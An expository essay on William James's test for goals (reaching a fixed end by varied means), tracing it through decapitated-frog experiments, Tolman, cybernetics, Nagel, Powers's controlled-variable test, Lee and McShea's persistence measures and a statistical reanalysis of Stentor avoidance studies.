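# Fixed ends by varying means as an experimental test for goals in organisms and AI

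## James's test and what it can establish

Goal-directed behaviour is aimed at an outcome, whereas other behaviour may merely end in one, and the two can look the same from outside. A common way to tell them apart is to block the subject's usual way of reaching the outcome, leave another way open, and see whether the subject still gets there. The best-known statement of this idea is in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by William James, an American psychologist and philosopher who wanted a rule for deciding which behaviour belonged to the study of mind. Biologists and psychologists have since run versions of his test on single cells, insects and rats, and researchers now run it on AI systems. Much of its appeal is that the experimenter does not have to question the subject or look inside it. It is hard to say what a positive result shows, and it was already hard in 1890, because James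 knew of frogs that passed the test with part or all of the brain missing.

An *end*, or goal, is the outcome that behaviour is thought to be aimed at. Until the experiment is over, it is only a *candidate end*, the experimenter's guess. The *means*, or route, are the actions that bring the outcome about. A *perturbation* is any change the experimenter makes to the subject or its surroundings to see how behaviour responds. A *barrier test* is a perturbation that blocks the usual route and leaves another open. A subject that then reaches the same outcome by a different route has *rerouted*.

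### Filings, bubbles, a frog and Romeo

James starts with a magnet. When it comes near iron filings, they fly to its surface, which someone who knew no physics might attribute to love. If a card covers the poles, the filings press against the card forever, although they could reach the magnet by moving a short way around the card's edge. Bubbles blown into the bottom of a pail of water behave similarly. They rise and join the air, but if a jar full of water is inverted over the pail, they remain stuck under the jar's bottom. They could have escaped by changing course slightly at the outset, or by descending to the rim once they were stuck.

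James contrasts the filings and bubbles with Romeo and a living frog. Romeo moves towards Juliet in as straight a line as the filings, but if a wall separates him from her, he climbs it or finds another way round. The frog, short of breath at the bottom of the water, at first swims straight up like the bubbles. When it meets the inverted jar, it explores, goes down again, and comes out round the brim.

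Unlike the Romeo example, the frog example is close to an experiment. The frog faces the same jar as the bubbles, so the bubbles serve as a control. The jar also leaves a way out at the bottom, as the card does at its edges. Without a way around the obstacle, failure to arrive would not be evidence against a goal, since Romeo in a sealed cell would fail just as the filings do.

James concludes that the mark of mind is "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment". He says that changing the conditions changes the result with lifeless materials, but with an intelligent agent it changes the activity and the result stays the same. He attributes this to the idea of an end not yet reached, which works together with the conditions to determine what the agent does. This causal claim goes well beyond what observing a frog in a jar can show.

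Usefulness alone does not meet James's criterion. Plant growth and digestion are useful, but James notes that most people suppose automatic mechanisms produce them. To credit a frog's spinal cord with intelligence, a physiologist has to show that the useful result stays the same when the machinery that produces it changes.

### The headless frog

Physiologists had been changing that machinery for almost forty years. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016), a lecture on the history of the dispute, describes the experiment that started it, published by the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger in 1853. The experimenter destroys the frog's brain, hangs the animal from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid off with one foot. The experimenter rinses the skin, waits five minutes, amputates that foot and applies the acid again. The frog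 then typically uses another foot or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface. William Rutherford reported in 1871 that this happens even when the spinal cord is all that remains of the frog's central nervous system.

James gives the same account with the acid on the right knee. He says that once the right foot is gone, the animal will "often" raise the left one, but sometimes the stump just waves in the air. In a later chapter he adds that after the stump's useless movements, many frogs pause, "as if for deliberation", and then quickly move the other foot to the spot. He gives no counts.

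Pflüger and his English ally George Henry Lewes thought the result ruled out a purely mechanical explanation. If the irritated skin set off the right leg as a trigger fires its own barrel of a shotgun, removing the right foot would spoil the wiping and no other attempt would follow, just as pulling the right trigger doesn't fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. If the leg moved *for the purpose* of removing the acid, one would expect a second attempt by other means.

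Friedrich Goltz, another German physiologist, made the inference about larger parts of the brain. He took out a frog's cerebral hemispheres and put the animal through the jar test, and it would often swim back down and emerge under the rim. He sewed up one leg of a brainless frog and laid it on its back, and it turned over by movements quite unlike the normal ones. Klein adds a case with light. If Goltz irritated the hind legs of a frog without hemispheres, it hopped towards a distant window and round a barrier in the way, and when he moved the barrier across the new path it found another. (Klein speaks of the jar frog as brainless. James has only the hemispheres missing, which fits better with what the English biologist T. H. Huxley, in *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870), reports of such operations: a frog without hemispheres still swims, while one that has also lost the optic lobes and cerebellum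 cannot even jump.)

These results were awkward for a criterion of mind, because if rerouting is the mark of mentality, a spinal cord has some mentality. Pflüger accepted this conclusion, and Huxley reports him as arguing that a kitten with a divided spinal cord has two souls.

The philosopher Rudolph Lotze objected early on, suggesting that the frog's nervous system had acquired these responses by training while the animal was whole. Huxley describes an experiment that counts against this. When the experimenter draws the headless frog's irritated leg up at a right angle to its body, the other leg gradually rises into the same odd position until it can rub off the acid. Few frogs are likely to have practised this movement, so remembered habits are not the whole explanation. The experiment does not show that the spinal cord has a mind, and Huxley did not think it had one.

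James admits that his criterion, read loosely, lets in nearly everything. Blinking at a cinder and throwing out one's hands in a fall both suit their occasions, so both look intelligent. Tightening the criterion to require that an organism find another way when blocked may not exclude even the blink. Lewes, whom Klein quotes, found that in frogs with nothing above the medulla (the lowest part of the brain), a light touch on the eye closes the lid, three or four touches bring up a foreleg to push the irritant away, and further touching turns the head aside.

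James says that he quotes Pflüger, Lewes and Goltz only to show what principle they rely on, and that whether they drew the right conclusion from it "we need not discuss here". As he words the principle there, *only* actions done for an end and with a choice of means are beyond doubt expressions of mind. That makes choice of means a requirement but not a guarantee, although his phrase "mark and criterion", a few pages earlier, suggests a guarantee. He then adopts the rule to mark off the subject matter of his book, a modest use that it can serve even if it misclassifies a few headless frogs.

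### Persistence and plasticity

The psychologists who adopted the idea cared less about the fence. Edward Tolman, later known for his experiments on rats in mazes, recalls in the National Academy of Sciences' *Edward Chace Tolman* (2024) that he read some James as a student and then took a philosophy course at Harvard with Ralph Barton Perry. In *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), he says he drew most of his conception of purpose from Perry. Tolman's main case is a hungry kitten that Edward Thorndike had shut in a cage with food outside. The kitten claws, bites and squeezes more or less at random until one of these acts happens to work the latch, then goes out and eats.

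Tolman notes that the kitten's acts vary and that they continue until one of them removes the condition that set them off, here hunger. He thinks this is enough to call the behaviour purposive, and he sees nothing non-mechanical in it. Perry had emphasised docility, meaning that the animal learns over repeated trials which act succeeds, but for Tolman a single trial would be enough. He cautions that the kitten may also stop because it is exhausted or because fear has replaced hunger, and in neither case has it fulfilled its purpose.

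By 1932 Tolman had restored docility to his definition of purpose. A review of his book *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* gives the definition as persistence plus docility, and notes that experimenters can find both in *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. Under James's reading, this would have been a worse version of the frog problem. It was not a problem for Tolman, because his definition concerned behaviour and made no claim about souls.

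Engineers arrived at something similar during the Second World War. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the work to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. They call it teleological if it is controlled by *negative feedback*, where signals from the goal correct the object's error as it goes. A clock is not purposeful, because its orderly movement is not directed to any particular final condition. A gun is not purposeful either, because people can use it for a purpose but hitting a target is not part of how it works. A torpedo with a target-seeking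 mechanism is purposeful. The paper never mentions James, and it emphasises error correction where he emphasised detours, so the two are linked more by similar ideas than by direct influence.

Philosophers of science, including Ernest Nagel, later settled on names for the two parts of this idea. *Persistence* is continued pursuit of an outcome after failure or obstruction. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach one outcome from many starting points and by many routes. Tolman's kitten shows both, since it varies its acts and keeps trying. Rerouting requires both. A fly that keeps butting the same window pane has persistence without plasticity, while a rat that knows five ways to the food but gives up at the first closed door has plasticity without persistence.

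### Four claims that a pass might support

People have drawn at least four conclusions from experiments in which a subject reroutes. Arguments about goals often go wrong because people treat evidence for a weak conclusion as if it established a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that the system has a *stable end state*, meaning that it tends to finish in the same condition from many different beginnings. A ball in a bowl does this, and so does rain. Clark Hull, in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937), quotes an analogy from the psychologist Albert Weiss, in which a raindrop falls from leaf to leaf, reaches the ground, travels over or under it and, like virtually every other drop, ends up in the ocean. Saying that the drop's purpose is to reach the ocean would mean only that it does reach it. Rerouting certainly supports this weakest claim, at least for the obstacles tried. But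 the drop will not go uphill to leave a hollow, whereas James's frog gets to the air by first swimming away from it.

*Regulation by feedback* is the stronger claim that the remaining distance to the goal, or the failure to reach it, changes what the system does next in a way that tends to close the gap. Rerouting tests this claim most directly. If failure made no difference to the frog, it would stay pressed against the top of the jar. In Pflüger's frog, the obvious signal is the acid itself, which keeps stinging after the stump has waved about and stops when a foot wipes it off. But an animal that wandered constantly would eventually get out from under a jar whether or not it needed air, so the experimenter should check that the searching starts with the need and stops when the animal reaches the goal.

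Feedback does not guarantee rerouting, either. The torpedo described in 1943 corrects its course when the target moves, but nothing in its described mechanism would steer it around a net. To reroute, a system needs a signal that it has not yet succeeded and other actions to try. Thorndike's kitten has both, which is enough to explain how it gets out.

Another claim is that the system has an *internal representation of the end*, something that stands for the outcome before it happens and helps to select the action. James included one in his explanation of why agents reach their ends, but his second chapter gives a reason not to infer one from a detour. He proposes there, in a scheme he admits is simplified, that an animal without hemispheres responds only to present objects, while a whole animal can respond to absent ones. The frogs that escaped from under Goltz's jar had no hemispheres. If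 James is right about them, an animal can find a way around an obstacle without any idea of the end.

How the subject finds the new route is better evidence for representation. Tolman imagines a man trapped in a burning hotel. He may rush at every exit as the kitten would, or he may stop, picture the corridor behind one door and the stairs beyond it, and go straight there. A subject that takes the right detour without trial and error gives stronger evidence of representation than the kitten does. Gary Cziko's history, in the chapter *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, describes an experiment from Tolman's laboratory. D. A. Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a maze to food, then put in a raised floor so that they had to wade. After a single run they did as well as before. Cziko concludes that they had learned where the goal box was and how to get there. They had plainly learned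 more than a sequence of swimming strokes, but a rat that had learned only which way to turn at each corner would also have passed. Making the outcome worthless and seeing whether the behaviour stops is a better test of whether the subject represents the goal.

The strongest claim is that the subject *wants* the outcome, in the sense that it feels something about it, or has any experience at all. Rerouting does not bear on this without a further premise that ties behaviour to feeling. Lewes had such a premise, and argued that any outward sign one chose could be found in a decapitated animal, so one must either grant sensation and will to headless frogs or deny them to whole ones. Huxley accepted the experiments but rejected the premise, and he thought no positive evidence on whether a frog is conscious was "attainable, or even conceivable". James remarked that one can "level up or level down"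 with these arguments for ever. Klein thinks James was right, and that the dispute ended around 1900 without a decisive experiment because research that treated behaviour as reflex was going well and no longer had a use for the question. He quotes a Harvard laboratory manual of 1911, in which Walter Cannon gives students directions for Pflüger's frog and then tells them, "Purposive movements are not necessarily intended movements." Cannon's only support for this is that the movements probably repeat what the frog learned while it was intact, as Lotze had suggested earlier.

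## Stating the suspected goal so that the test can refute it

An experiment can show whether the movements of Pflüger's frog were aimed at removing the acid or at something that usually comes with removing it, though perhaps no experiment can show whether the frog wanted to be rid of the acid. To test the aim, the experimenter has to say beforehand what result would count against the proposed goal. Saying only that the frog reaches some end by different routes doesn't specify such a result, because far too many things reach some end by different routes.

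### Marbles, pendulums and Nagel's condition

Mark Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* uses the example of a marble in a bowl. Wherever the marble starts on the side, it ends up at the bottom, and if someone knocks it away, it comes back. It therefore has both plasticity and persistence with respect to the "goal" of lying at the bottom. An ordinary pendulum has both with respect to hanging still, even if gusts of wind keep pushing it. Nagel conceded that these two signs of goal-directedness turn up in "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored".

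Accepting the result that marbles have goals would make the word "goal" useless, and nothing could count as malfunctioning. A faulty thermostat that settles at 40 degrees is persistent and plastic with respect to 40 degrees, so 40 degrees would be its goal.

Nagel replied that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that within limits any value of one can occur with any value of the others. The marble fails this condition because its position on the side, together with gravity and the shape of the bowl, fixes the force that pushes it back. A thermostat does better because nothing in the physics of rooms or furnaces ties a temperature of 15 degrees to a burning furnace. If someone cuts the wire from the sensor, the furnace can be on or off at any temperature. A homing missile is similar, since the direction of the target does not determine the angle of the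 fins until an engineer connects the fins to the sensor.

With the wire in place, however, temperature and furnace vary together, so a strict reading of the condition excludes the thermostat as well as the marble. Nagel therefore discounted any dependence that the system itself creates. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up, reducing its steam supply. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms.

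Bedau finds counterexamples to each of several readings of the condition. If it requires only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because air temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. If it requires two independent *restoring* forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet passes, while a thermostat that can only heat would presumably fail. He thinks the amended version fails too, because a shattered bowl no longer balances the forces on the marble, so this balance also depended on how someone had put the system together.

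The last comparison isn't quite fair to Nagel. An engine disconnected from its governor still runs, and the governor's arms still swing, whereas breaking the bowl removes the force that returns the marble. An experimenter can therefore look for a connection that carries a signal of the deviation to whatever corrects it. Cutting that connection should stop the correction but leave the parts at both ends working. Thermostats and missiles have such a connection, unlike a marble in a bowl.

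Bedau argues that marbles and pendulums lack goals because their return to equilibrium is of no value to anything. If a marble in a bowl served some creature as its organ of balance, it would be part of a goal-directed system, although it would roll exactly as before. If he is right, no perturbation can establish goal-directedness in the full sense. Perturbations can still help to decide which of several outcomes a system is organised to reach, and experimenters can learn a lot from that.

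### Goals that do not exist and goals that coincide

In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties for accounts that define purpose by feedback from the goal. One is that the goal object may not exist. People have searched for the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail, but no signal from either could have corrected their course, as Lee and McShea explain the objection in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020). Douglas Ehring later made a related complaint about Nagel's definition, which left out impossible goals because it required that the system be able to reach its goal.

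Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, offers a solution to the problem of the missing object. William Powers, who applied control engineering to psychology, argued that a living control system compares what it senses with a *reference signal* set inside it, so the goal does not have to be an object in the world that sends anything to the system. In his experiments, a person held a control stick and watched a cursor, a short bar of light, move up and down a screen. The cursor's position was the sum of the stick's position and a slowly varying random disturbance that the person could not see. When Powers asked people to hold the cursor in "some other position" than the centre, they held it there as well as they had at the centre, although nothing on the screen marked the position they chose.

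This works for a goal that has no marker. It helps less with the Grail, because the searcher never finds anything that an experimenter could see him keep. A hypothesis about him has to concern the search itself, such as where he looks, which cups he picks up and puts down again, and what would make him stop.

Scheffler's other difficulty is that one movement may fit several possible goals. A man walking towards the station may also be walking towards the bakery beside it and away from his office. If he goes around some roadworks, any of the three could still be his goal, so we can't tell from the detour which one it is.

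Powers built this problem into an experiment. He showed people four cursors side by side, each with its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four, pushing the first and third one way and the second and fourth the other. He first asked people to pick one cursor and hold it steady, which they did while the other three wandered. He then asked them to hold some other aspect of the display constant, without telling them what. Most were baffled at first, and some needed broad hints. Eventually most found that they could keep two cursors level with each other, or three in a straight line, or three at a fixed angle. Powers counts sixteen aspects that a person could hold constant, though only one at a time.

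Every movement of the handle affects all sixteen aspects, so nobody can tell from the hand movements alone which one the person has chosen. The disturbances make it possible to tell, because they push the aspects in different ways and the person consistently cancels the effect on only one. In *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013) gave sixteen students a similar task, in which each controlled a shape, a motion or a sequence in the same animated display by the same means.

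### Powers's test for the controlled quantity

As a procedure, Powers's test comes to six steps.

1. Guess a variable that the subject may be keeping constant, and define it so that it can be recorded as a number. "The height of the first cursor" will do, and so will "the gap between the first cursor and the fourth".
2. Disturb the variable. The subject should have no way to detect the disturbance except through its effect on the variable. Powers used random disturbances because a critic had suggested, "apparently seriously", that his subjects were memorising the regular waves he used at first.
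3. Work out how much the variable would have varied if nothing had opposed the disturbance, and compare this with how much it did vary. If the two are about equal, the guess is wrong.
4. If the variable varied much less than expected, find out what opposed the disturbance. In Powers's experiments it was the handle, whose movements typically mirrored the disturbance with a correlation above 0.99 in size.
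5. Stop the subject from sensing the variable, and leave everything else as it was. When Powers covered the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard, the person lost control of it. Covering the other cursors had no effect.
6. If the guess fails at any point, make another and begin again.

Looking for the stimulus that best predicts the behaviour, as many experimenters would do first, can miss the variable a person is controlling. In Powers's data, the position of the controlled cursor normally had a correlation below 0.1 with the position of the handle, because the person was removing nearly all the variation that could have produced a correlation. A standard analysis would therefore lead an experimenter to discard the cursor as irrelevant, even though the disturbance could reach the person only through it.

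The marble example shows why the cardboard is needed. A marble in a bowl on a rocking boat strays much less than it would on a flat tray, so it passes step 3, and in step 4 the experimenter finds gravity and the sides of the bowl. It fails step 5 because it has no sensing to cut off. A thermostat passes step 5, since the room's temperature will drift if someone wraps the sensor in insulation. Step 5 serves roughly the purpose Nagel intended for his independence condition, and an experimenter can carry it out.

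The procedure also guards against mistaking a side effect for the goal. *Living Control Systems*, a 2025 review of honey-bee behaviour, gives an explanation of the knee-jerk reflex by Richard Marken, a psychologist who has worked extensively with Powers's theory. According to Marken, the doctor's hammer stretches the thigh muscle, the muscle contracts to resist, and the visible kick is a side effect of keeping the muscle at its resting length. If so, an experimenter who took the kick for the goal would be testing the wrong variable.

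For step 3, Marken's website Mindreadings gives a stability factor:

S = 1 − V_obs / V_exp

V_obs is the variance the experimenter observes in the variable, and V_exp is the variance it would have had if the subject had not been controlling it. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. S is near 0 when there is no control and near 1 when control is almost perfect. Other versions of the measure use different scales. Mindreadings' *Nature of Control* defines stability as the ratio of expected to observed variation, so a score of 1 means no control. On Powers's scale, 0 means no control, and controlled cursors typically scored between −4 and −9.

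In one of Marken's demonstrations, a person adjusts the width of a rectangle to keep it the same size as a circle. "Size" might mean area or perimeter, so there are two hypotheses. Suppose the computer sets the height to 4, 6 and 9, and an unrealistically steady person responds with widths of 9, 6 and 4. The last two columns of the table give the values that would have resulted if the width had stayed at 6.

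| Height | Width | Area | Perimeter | Area, width fixed | Perimeter, width fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 26 | 24 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 24 | 36 | 24 |
| 9 | 4 | 36 | 26 | 54 | 30 |
| **Variance** | | 0 | 0.89 | 152 | 16.9 |

For area, S = 1 − 0/152 = 1. For perimeter, S = 1 − 0.89/16.9 = 0.95. Someone who had tested only the perimeter would have wrongly concluded from this high score that the person was controlling it. The choice of heights causes the mistake, because keeping the area of a nearly square rectangle constant also keeps its perimeter nearly constant. With heights of 6, 12 and 18, the person's widths would be 6, 3 and 2, and the perimeter would go from 24 to 30 to 40. The area would still score 1, but the perimeter's score would drop to 0.55. A high score for one guess is therefore weak evidence until the test includes a disturbance that would give rival guesses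 clearly different scores.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Powers's test looks for the variable that a subject controls. Lee and McShea took the goal as given and tried to measure how strongly an organism pursues it. They define persistence as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves the organism makes in some region, G is the number that take it closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so if it moved at random. Random movement scores 0 and unfailing movement towards the goal scores 1. R is there because of walls and edges. A bacterium at the rim of a dish can hardly help moving towards the centre. For plasticity they plot the length of the path against the distance from the goal at the start, fit a line, and take 1 divided by its slope. An organism that always goes straight to the goal scores 1, and one that travels five extra units for every extra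 unit of starting distance scores 0.2.

Lee and McShea first applied both measures to *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. In most of the channel, about 52 per cent of the bacteria's half-second moves were up the gradient, which gives a persistence of about 0.04 with R at 0.5. Plasticity was 0.71. In their other demonstration, a person with one finger on a metal plate searched forty times for a heat source hidden beneath it. At most distances persistence was between 0.08 and 0.47, and plasticity was 0.18. The bacteria scored low on persistence and high on plasticity, while the person showed the opposite pattern. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. They warn against comparing the two species because the set-ups were so different.

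Both plasticity figures call for some caution. The bacterial figure counts only the bacteria that reached the goal line during filming, which probably favours direct swimmers. In the human case, the finger could move only along grid lines, but the starting distance was measured in a straight line, so even a perfect searcher would usually have scored below 1. The person also felt no heat, on average, until the finger was about four grid units from the source, so much of the path was a search without any signal.

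A bigger limitation for anyone who wants to find out what the goal is is that the experimenter must already know where it is to use the measures. Lee and McShea drew the bacteria's goal line across the channel at an arbitrary place, and when they drew it further up the gradient, the plasticity of the same bacteria fell from 0.71 to 0.50. The measures also leave out James's obstacle, because persistence here is only a bias towards the goal from wherever the organism happens to be. A marble sinking slowly through syrup to the bottom of its bowl would score close to 1 on both measures. Lee and McShea set no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed, and they say the numbers alone aren't enough to decide whether it is. The persistence measure can still help to refute a candidate goal, since finding no bias towards it at any distance is evidence against it.

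### The form of a testable hypothesis

A usable hypothesis consists of a candidate end, at least two rival ends, and a perturbation under which they would lead to different behaviour. The best rivals are outcomes that normally occur together with the candidate. In James's version of the frog experiment, for example, the frog may be trying to reach air, to get out from under the jar or, if the daylight comes from above, to reach the brightest place. All three hypotheses predict that it will swim down and come out round the brim.

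We can tell them apart by imagining a pocket of air left at the top of the inverted jar and a lamp on the floor of the pail beneath the jar.

| Hypothesis | James's jar | Jar with air pocket and lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Reach air (candidate) | Out round the brim | Rises into the pocket and stays |
| Get out from under the jar (rival) | Out round the brim | Out round the brim |
| Reach the brightest place (rival) | Out round the brim | Goes down to the lamp and stays |

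Another possibility is that a frog short of breath thrashes about until it happens to breathe. This too would leave the frog in the pocket, so the experimenter would have to start frogs from several places and check whether they reach it more directly than random movement would take them. The goal "reach air" may also need to be more specific. If the frogs do stay in the pocket, filling it with nitrogen would help to show whether they are seeking oxygen or only a surface where they can put their nostrils out of the water.

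Before running the test, the experimenter has to know what the frog can sense and do. Mansell and Huddy, quoted in *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery*, ask for the perceptual information available to the subject, its means of controlling what it perceives, and the disturbances to that control. If the frog can't see the lamp, its failure to swim there is no evidence about whether its goal is to reach light.

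The predictions should differ in something observers can record without interpretation, such as where the frog is after a minute, or which direction a desert ant runs after an experimenter moves it, even if that direction leads away from its nest. Frogs will not all do the same thing, so the experimenter should also decide in advance how to compare the hypotheses statistically. If nearly all the frogs settle by the lamp, "reach air" is wrong, even if they found many ways out of the jar.

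## Repeating the obstacle in experiments on the single-celled Stentor

James's frog met the jar once and got out from under it. In a harder trial, the experimenter leaves the obstacle in place, so that one response after another fails, and records what the subject does next. Herbert Spencer Jennings, an American zoologist, ran trials of this kind on a single cell and described them in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906). His opponent, the physiologist Jacques Loeb, thought that such organisms moved by *tropisms*, direct reactions to a force like light or gravity acting unevenly on the body (Gershman et al., 2021, *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*). A tropism should produce the same movement whenever the same force acts, but Jennings's cell did not always move the same way.

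The cell was *Stentor roeseli*, which is shaped like a trumpet. It fixes its narrow end to a bit of debris and surrounds its lower half with a tube of mucus. Beating hairs called cilia around the wide end draw water and food to the mouth. A *Paramecium* in a dead end has to try other directions, but an anchored *Stentor* can respond to an irritant in several quite different ways, the most drastic of which is swimming away.

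### Jennings's carmine experiments

Jennings used a fine pipette to release a cloud of small grains of carmine, a red dye, into the water flowing to the mouth. For a short time the cell swallows the grains. Then it bends to one side, usually twisting on its stalk, and it may do this more than once. If the grains keep coming, the cilia reverse for an instant and push the water away. If that fails too, the cell contracts into its tube, where neither the grains nor food can reach it.

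After about half a minute the cell stretches out again. If the carmine is still there, the cell contracts at once instead of bending again, and may keep contracting for ten or fifteen minutes. In the end it contracts violently inside the tube until its foot breaks loose, and it leaves. It may swim out of the front of the tube, but if that takes it into the carmine, it often forces its way out backwards through the tube's wall. This is the closest thing in the account to the frog's detour. The cell then creeps over nearby surfaces, often for ten or twenty minutes, before it builds a new tube away from the carmine.

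Jennings reasoned that the carmine and everything else outside the cell had stayed the same, so the cell itself must have changed. He also denied that the responses form a fixed chain in which each act triggers the next, because the cell sometimes skips a step or swaps two, and the series can stop at any point if the irritation stops. He concluded that each response occurs because the earlier ones have failed. If he was right, the cell was switching to other means when one failed, and its possible goal was to get rid of the irritant.

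A rival explanation is that irritation builds up, and that the cell responds mildly to mild irritation and strongly to strong irritation. The cell would then be reacting to how irritated it is, without having to register that a response has failed. Conditions were not quite constant for the cell, since it had been swallowing carmine. We can't decide between the two accounts from Jennings's observations, because he gave no counts for the carmine series and did not describe how individual cells differed.

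### A failed replication with another species

In 1967 J. H. Reynierse and G. L. Walsh re-examined Jennings's work, and for decades afterwards specialists regarded his sequence as unreproducible. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, explain why the 1967 study did not reproduce it. Reynierse and Walsh could not obtain *S. roeseli*, so they used its relative *Stentor coeruleus*, which strongly prefers to swim. They also recast the experiment as classical conditioning, with a needle prod signalling a squirt of carmine. They reported that their cells quickly became free-swimming when the carmine arrived, under all experimental conditions.

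Reynierse and Walsh tested cells that readily swim off, so the fact that the cells swam off doesn't show what a cell that usually stays put will do before it leaves. Barrier tests on other new subjects can go wrong in the same way. If the new subject has an easy exit that the original subject lacked, the intermediate responses may never appear.

Even with the right species, *S. roeseli* bought from a supplier, Dexter and colleagues found that carmine rarely provoked avoidance. They remark that they could easily have concluded that Jennings's procedure did not work. They suggest that carmine, which comes from an insect, may have changed in composition since his day. After trying several other suspensions, including glass and sand, they settled on polystyrene beads two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water containing 0.1 per cent sodium azide, a poison.

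### Seventy cells on video

The experimenters placed a fine glass needle beside each cell's mouth and opened a tap to release a pulse of beads. They gave another pulse when the cell seemed to have returned to rest, rather than on a fixed schedule. From the videos, they recorded each time a cell bent, altered the beating of its cilia, contracted or detached. Bending and ciliary changes often came together, so they counted them as one kind of response, called "milder" here.

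Dexter and colleagues list 70 cells, of which 44 detached. All 44 contracted before they detached, and 30 of them also gave a milder response before detaching. To test the order of the responses, they took the cells that had both given a milder response and contracted. This group also had 44 cells, made up of those 30 and 14 that did not detach. The milder response came first in 40 of the 44.

Dexter and colleagues compared each count with the count expected by chance. If each of N cells had a probability of one half, the expected count would be N/2, with a standard deviation of √N/2. For 44 cells, the expected count is 22 and the standard deviation is 3.3, so a count of 44 is 6.6 standard deviations above chance, 40 is 5.4 above, and 30 is 2.4 above. Dexter and colleagues conclude that the statistics strongly support Jennings's hierarchy, though few cells showed all of it.

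One half is a poor baseline for testing whether a response occurred before detachment. Something cells do all the time would precede detachment in 44 cases out of 44, and something they do once a day would precede it in almost none, but neither result would be evidence about a hierarchy. The perfect score for contraction is also hard to interpret because, in Jennings's description, violent contractions break the foot loose. If that is how a *Stentor* detaches, contraction has to come first whether or not the responses form a hierarchy.

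One half makes more sense as a baseline for which of two responses came first, but only if the cell is equally prone to both. If a stimulated cell bends and contracts independently, and bends nine times as often, bending will come first in about nine cells out of ten even without a hierarchy. That is close to the 40 of 44 observed. The count of 40 of 44 also leaves out 25 cells that contracted and never gave a milder response. Of the 69 cells that contracted, 40 did something milder first and 29 went straight to contracting.

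Jennings's account makes the sharper prediction that a cell that has already contracted should contract again at once when the irritant returns. The published sequences include 47 cases in which such a cell received a new pulse and contracted again. A milder response came before the contraction in 20 of them, or 43 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for first contractions. The change is in the direction Jennings described, but a difference of this size could easily be chance, and 43 per cent is far above the near zero his description would lead one to expect.

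Dexter and colleagues say they realised they needed control observations only when they began analysing the data. As a partial substitute, they used the stretch of video before each cell's first pulse. Half of these stretches lasted 30 seconds or less, four had zero length, and together they total about 45 minutes. They contain ten instances of the four behaviours, nine of them milder responses. That is roughly one milder response every five minutes, so spontaneous bending probably doesn't explain most of the bending that followed a pulse.

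The pre-pulse video can't separate the effect of the beads from the effect of the jet that carried them. That would take a *sham change*, a control that disturbs the subject as visibly as the real perturbation but leaves its situation as it was. Here the control would be a pulse of plain water, and Dexter and colleagues report none. It matters because Jennings found that a fine jet of plain water makes a resting *Stentor* contract. Dexter and colleagues also say that they can't tell whether the cells were reacting to the arrival of a pulse, to its duration, or to azide accumulating over several pulses. The last possibility parallels the rival explanation of Jennings's result, in which swallowed carmine accumulates instead of azide.

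### The coin toss between contracting and leaving

The best-known finding of the 2019 work concerns the last step. Dexter and colleagues plotted the share of cells still attached after each contraction and found that it fell exponentially, at a rate of 0.689 per contraction. If a cell has the same chance *p* of leaving after every contraction, the share still attached after *k* contractions is

(1 − p)^k

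and the fitted rate gives p = 1 − e^(−0.689) = 0.50. The cells behaved as if each one tossed a fair coin after every contraction, left on heads and stayed on tails, and took no account of earlier tosses. A process like this is called *memoryless*.

The fit uses only the 44 cells that eventually left. The table compares them with the coin model's predictions, then gives the counts for all the cells that contracted.

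| Contraction | Still attached after it (of the 44 that left) | Predicted by a fair coin | All cells that made this contraction | Left before contracting again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 19 | 22 | 69 | 25 (36%) |
| 2nd | 10 | 11 | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| 3rd | 7 | 5.5 | 18 | 3 (17%) |
| 4th | 5 | 2.8 | 12 | 2 (17%) |
| 5th | 4 | 1.4 | 9 | 1 (11%) |
| 6th | 1 | 0.7 | 8 | 3 (38%) |

A fair coin fits the 44 cells that left quite well, since they left after 47 per cent of their 93 contractions. But counting only cells that left biases this figure upwards. The other 26 cells contracted 81 times without leaving, and including them gives 44 departures in 174 contractions, or 25 per cent. Dividing departures by all contractions is the usual way to estimate a constant chance of leaving when some subjects have not left by the end of the observation. The estimate could be too low here, because some cells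 may have stayed only because the beads had drifted away. Even so, there seems little reason to think the chance is exactly one half, so the question of how the cell tosses so fair a coin, which Dexter and colleagues call intriguing, may not need an answer.

The chance of leaving doesn't look constant either. Over all the cells, it falls from 36 per cent after the first contraction to 14 per cent after the third and later ones (10 departures in 72 contractions). Excluding one cell that contracted twenty times after a single pulse raises the later figure to 19 per cent. If repeated failure pushed cells towards leaving, the figure should rise. But the cells may have differed from the start. If those most likely to leave went early, the group's rate could fall even if each remaining cell's own chance stayed fixed or rose a little. Each cell usually leaves only once while the experimenters are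 watching, so the videos can't distinguish these possibilities.

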